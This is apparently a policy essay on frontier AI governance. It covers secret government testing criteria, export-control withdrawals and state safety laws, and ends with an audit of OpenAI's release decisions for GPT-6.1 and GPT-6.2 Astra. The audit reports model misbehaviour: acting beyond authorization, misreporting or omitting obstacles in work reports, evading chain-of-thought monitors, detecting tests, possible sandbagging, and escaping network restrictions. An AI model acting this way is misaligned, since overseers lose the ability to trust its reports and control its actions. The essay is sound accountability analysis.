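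A Semafor columnist defended part of this secrecy, arguing that officials are hiding little because nobody yet has a reliable way to certify an AI model as safe. In the columnist's view, the tests mainly give the government early warning of new abilities, and it has good reason to keep what it learns about cyberattacks private. This argument supports withholding particular results, but it does not explain why the criteria are secret, particularly since the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, which therefore know more about it than the people it is meant to protect. A developer that has gone through this process still owes the public its own reasons for releasing the model.

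The accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September is public but has no legal force. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* says it was presented as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". The signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, promised "robust internal controls". The accord is at most morally binding. A company that broke it could lose the trust of the other companies and the public, but the accord would not entitle anyone to a remedy.

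On 12 June, by contrast, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Customers regained access on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

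A forced withdrawal is a release decision, so the people it affects are owed reasons and a way to object. American export law provides little of either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual public consultation rules and from ordinary court review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or ask officials to reconsider, but a hospital that relied on one of the models had no obvious way to contest losing it for 19 days. Even a full private explanation to Anthropic would not have met the publicity condition. The government finished its testing framework only after the models had returned, and then kept it confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the withdrawal matched how officials judge other models.

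Officials may need to act within hours if a model is dangerous, and they may be unable to describe the danger in detail. They could still announce the general kind of danger, the condition for restoring access, and a date by which an independent reviewer will examine the order. Without this information, a government could use the same power to punish a company it dislikes, and outsiders could not tell whether the danger was real.

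### Box-ticking, incumbents and foreign rivals

Companies that face penalties for missing a step may concentrate on the steps and neglect the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The American state laws add to this problem because they fine companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a company runs the least risk of a fine if its framework is vague.

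Better rules can reduce box-ticking but probably won't eliminate it. A regulator can require a framework to state measurable thresholds and ask the company to defend a particular release in writing, which is harder to do mechanically than filling in a form. New York may be able to adopt rules like these. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's new office can write rules as needed, a broad power that California's agency lacks.

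A related worry is that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation while smaller competitors can't. If an Illinois audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. Capitol News Illinois reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, was among the industry groups that contested the audit requirement. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 suggests that a leading company can live with binding rules, but such a company could also benefit if its rivals find those rules harder to meet.

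The revenue threshold addresses much of this worry, because companies below it are exempt from the framework and audit duties. But a small company can still build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that this might happen and that further legislation might then be necessary. Basing the duties on a model's capabilities would close this gap, and the state could subsidise audits for small developers.

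The hardest objection to answer is that strict rules may slow American and European companies, letting developers elsewhere reach the frontier first and take fewer precautions. Current state laws cause little delay, because a company can publish its report and release its model on the same day. They can also apply to foreign companies. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the RAISE Act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, wherever the company is based. However, a developer with no assets in New York could ignore the fine, and one that publishes its weights does not need a local office to reach users there.

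Laws that include a real power to stop a release would delay companies more, so the objection has more force against them. Legislators can limit the delay by restricting that power to models that fail a published criterion and by setting a deadline for each decision. Under common rules, a careful company also no longer has to fear that a domestic rival will gain by skipping the same tests.

Governments may hesitate to use the powers they have. Soares reports that after Brussels announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". DWT explains that a separate executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. An agreement between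 governments would do more to answer the objection than any single law. Uuk reports that the Commission is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

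## A worked audit of two release decisions

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 17 November it released the closely related GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Outsiders have only OpenAI's documents, what its staff told reporters, and the findings of a few outside testers. These sources are enough to audit how OpenAI justified each decision, but not to establish whether either Astra model was safe.

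### What OpenAI decided and where it explained itself

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it to reporters the same day. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the two faults behind the decision. The model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it "communicates back to the user" about its work. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, and it misreported what it had and had not done. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult.

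OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists benefits such as better slides and spreadsheets, a new high on a test of scientific work, and API prices for Astra 20% lower than for GPT-6 Astra, the previous release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the same day, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its main findings. Both models met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released externally that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

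Those labels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model with a Critical capability also needs safeguards that meet this standard during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

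Two other OpenAI documents are relevant. *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 release, describes the reviews a model passes through during research, internal use, and release to customers.

### Rules for marking

An auditor can put the same eight questions to both decisions, one for each thing a fair process has to supply, and give each answer one of four marks:

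- Met: a published passage about this model lets an outsider check the answer.
- Partly met: the published passage answers only part of the question, or describes OpenAI's practice in general.
- Not met: OpenAI has no known public answer, and only a public answer would do.
- Impossible to tell: the step may have happened in private, and nothing published settles it.

A firm's silence counts differently for the last two marks. If it publishes nothing about appeals, the mark is "not met", because an appeal route that nobody can find is useless. If it publishes nothing about outside review, the auditor can't tell whether the standard was met, because a review can do some good even if the public never hears of it. The marks below are based on what anyone could find in early December 2026 and should change if new documents turn up.

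Auditors should save every document on the day it appears, because companies edit them. OpenAI revised the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September, six days after the model launched, and recorded the revision in a change log. On the day GPT-6.2 came out, thezvi noticed that OpenAI had softened a passage on AI self-improvement, which had implied that something was coming and now implied that it might happen someday.

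### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Keeping a model from customers removes only part of the danger to outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that OpenAI's recent incidents with rogue agents came largely from internal evaluations, and that the company did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jasper Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) adds that OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

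The November post describes the safeguards for models in internal use only in general terms. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that staff can give such models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI relies more at that stage on alignment and live monitoring. The company has also built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure is a limited guide to how quickly OpenAI can stop a model, because it leaves out the time people take to decide to give the order. Mint reports that in an incident on 20 September, involving a different model, monitors raised the alarm 15 minutes after the model got round its network restrictions, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

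| Question | What the public record holds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| What criterion decided it? | Jain named two faults. OpenAI has not published the level of performance it required. | Partly met |
| Who decided? | In general, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject" its safety advisers' recommendations (OpenAI). Nobody has said who decided here. | Partly met |
| What was the evidence? | Mint lists kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI gave no scores, and the model has no known system card. | Not met |
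| What risk remains? | OpenAI describes general protections for internal use, but did not say whether it would keep testing this model (ITPro). | Partly met |
| What did OpenAI leave out, and why? | No known statement. | Not met |
| Did outsiders review it? | The British government's AI Security Institute published results that day, but for GPT-6 Astra. | Impossible to tell |
| Can people challenge it? | No known route, for customers or anyone else. | Not met |
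| Can anyone enforce the rules? | A Critical model needs safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans" (OpenAI). OpenAI has not said whether this model was Critical. | Impossible to tell |

The last row is odd, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and OpenAI had described its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as state of the art in cybersecurity. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical, the framework's development rules apply for as long as OpenAI keeps working on it. Anyone who wants to hold the company to those rules needs to know how the model was classified.

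A decision with no "met" marks can still be a good one. Jackson objects strongly to a private firm having this power, yet thinks OpenAI made the right call. The cancellation came a day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A firm's stated reason is more believable when acting on it loses the firm money. Calling a model too dangerous to sell could also be good advertising, but Jackson notes that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

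OpenAI also gets some credit for announcing the principle in advance. On 3 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had to be willing to "withhold further scaling when our confidence in safety is not sufficient" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). Scaling means building larger and more capable models, so the remark applies only loosely to releases, and it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

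### Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI published far more about the release, including results unfavorable to it. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, both new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting.

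According to the card, OpenAI planned at launch to limit access to a version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small group of separately approved customers. Four outside organisations tested the models before the card appeared. The AI Security Institute and the company Irregular looked at cyberattacks, while SecureBio and Sequitur Research looked at biology.

| Question | What the public record holds | Mark |
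|---|---|---|
| What criterion decided it? | OpenAI releases a High model only once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk (OpenAI). It gives no numerical limit for what remains. | Partly met |
| Who decided? | The same general roles. The card's own wording is "we determined" (thezvi). | Partly met |
| What was the evidence? | Test results for each danger, with regressions and outsiders' findings (thezvi). | Met |
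| What risk remains? | The card describes how a model could corrupt research that "later decisions rely on" (thezvi). No known estimate says how likely this is or who would suffer. | Partly met |
| What did OpenAI leave out, and why? | OpenAI has introduced "safety cases" (OpenAI), but none for these models is known to be public, so nobody can compare it with the card. | Impossible to tell |
| Did outsiders review it? | Four organisations tested capabilities. None is known to have reviewed the decision. | Partly met |
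| Can people challenge it? | No known route. | Not met |
| Can anyone enforce the rules? | Californian and EU law impose duties on OpenAI, but the people at risk have no clear way to start a case. | Partly met |

The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board clear roles, but the November post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the group saw this release, what it advised, or whether leadership followed the advice. One sentence in the system card would have answered these questions, and the mark for the decision-maker could then have been higher.

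Enforcement depends partly on which document contains a promise. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework addresses current legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. The company might therefore face no penalty under the AI safety laws for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

### Three marks that auditors could dispute

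The "met" for GPT-6.2's evidence is the most generous mark in either table. A strict auditor would treat test scores as weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use if it often recognises tests. thezvi reads the biology results this way. Scores on OpenAI's own High-level tests fell slightly and two leading experts found Astra weak at thinking up threats, yet Sequitur found large improvements. thezvi's best explanation is that Astra sensed it was being tested and, deliberately or not, performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

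A more lenient auditor would reply that readers can make this argument only because OpenAI published the conflicting results and admitted the model's growing awareness of tests. The lenient auditor has the stronger argument here, because the question is whether outsiders can examine the evidence, and thezvi has just done so. The strict auditor's worry is about how much danger remains, which is a good reason not to raise the mark in that row.

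Auditors could also dispute the "partly met" rating for outside review. Four organisations, including a government institute, produced findings, some of which disagreed with OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI did not dictate them. Few releases get this much outside review, so an auditor who compares OpenAI with the rest of the industry could fairly rate it "fully met".

The case for the lower mark is that the testers mostly measured what the models can do, while a release decision also depends on how the models behave and how well their safeguards hold. For example, OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was less likely overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The AI Security Institute tested whether the models would mount supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people rely on. But GPT-6 Astra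 completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

Both findings can be true. The institute looked at one kind of misbehaviour, tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and warned that the model may have acted differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. But OpenAI's main reassurance about GPT-6.2's behaviour is that it resembles GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which reassures only readers who were already comfortable with GPT-6 Astra. An outside opinion on that comparison would have been more useful than another capability score.

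The "not met" rating for GPT-6.1 Astra's evidence raises the question of whether a firm owes the public test results for a product it has decided not to sell. An auditor could argue that it owes very little, because the decision exposes no customers or their victims to the model, OpenAI can reverse it at any time, and requiring a dossier on every abandoned model may lead companies to abandon fewer. On this view, stating the two faults plainly is enough for "partly met", and perhaps for "met".

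Another auditor would answer that the people who wanted the model are owed reasons too, and that OpenAI still has the model and is building on its base. Publishing need not take much work. When OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had sections on respecting warnings and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. A page of the same results for GPT-6.1 Astra would have covered the faults that Jain described. The argument for publishing those results became much stronger in November, because they are the natural baseline for the model that OpenAI did release.

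### What OpenAI explained each time

OpenAI named the faults that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but gave no measurements. It published many measurements when it released GPT-6.2, but it is not known to have said how the new models performed against the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet. The headline comparisons in the GPT-6.2 card are with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

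This matters more because the faults are related. One of Jain's two complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra was how it told users about its work, and GPT-6.2 is worse than GPT-6 Astra at mentioning obstacles when it reports its work. OpenAI may well have a good answer. It says in the launch post that the omissions showed up in two tests, that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce them, and that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Failing to mention a missing file is also less serious than claiming to have done work that wasn't done. But a reader still has to guess which of these points persuaded the people who approved the release.

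Publishing four numbers would remove the guesswork. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-6 Astra misreports its work in 4% of test tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra in 9% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 5%, and that OpenAI's limit is 6%. Readers could see that GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaces, but that OpenAI applied the same limit to both decisions. If GPT-6.2 Astra instead scored 8% and OpenAI had raised the limit to 10% since September, readers could see that it had loosened its standard.

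OpenAI also described its standard in two different ways. The framework sets a minimum, so the company cannot release a High model, however useful, until the safeguards are good enough. Jain described a trade-off, in which a model that stays strictly within its limits may also give up too easily. Firms do have to strike that balance in training. If they also strike it when deciding on a release, a model's usefulness could make up for some dishonesty, and the public should know that.

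OpenAI has also been unclear about what it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reporters wrote that it had scrapped the release, but its November post cites the model as an example of holding back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds more like a delay. Customers planning around the model would want to know whether the release was cancelled or delayed, and what result would have allowed it.

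Neither explanation came early enough for anyone to object. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper, and OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on the day of the release. Lateness matters more for the GPT-6.2 release, although OpenAI keeps both models on its own computers and could still restrict them.

### Which gaps OpenAI could close alone

OpenAI could raise about half of these marks by publishing things it already has, without revealing how it trains its models. It could state the level of honesty and obedience it requires and how all three Astra models scored against it. It could say what the Safety Advisory Group recommended on each model, whether anyone dissented, and whether staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra and with what access. It could also add a notice of what the system card omits and publish the safety case with the dangerous details removed.

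More disclosure would not settle whether OpenAI's bar is high enough, because that is a judgement the company makes about other people's safety. Nor would it create an independently chosen panel to hear objections or give anyone the power to order a remedy. Jackson wants governments to assess each model and decide whether it is safe enough to release. Washington's secret testing framework shows why a public body would also need to publish its criteria.

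Comparing companies also requires an institution. OpenAI says it paused training its most capable models this autumn without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared standards that would require a company to show that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce those limits and what governments would do.

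It would be hard to leave even the measuring to the companies. OpenAI suggests setting the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A body that tested every company's models on the same text, outside their training data, could make the figures comparable, but only if the companies were required to give it access.

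An evaluator with access to OpenAI's files could help sooner. Transluce, for example, could begin its planned follow-up on release decisions by scoring GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests and publishing the standard OpenAI applied to each.
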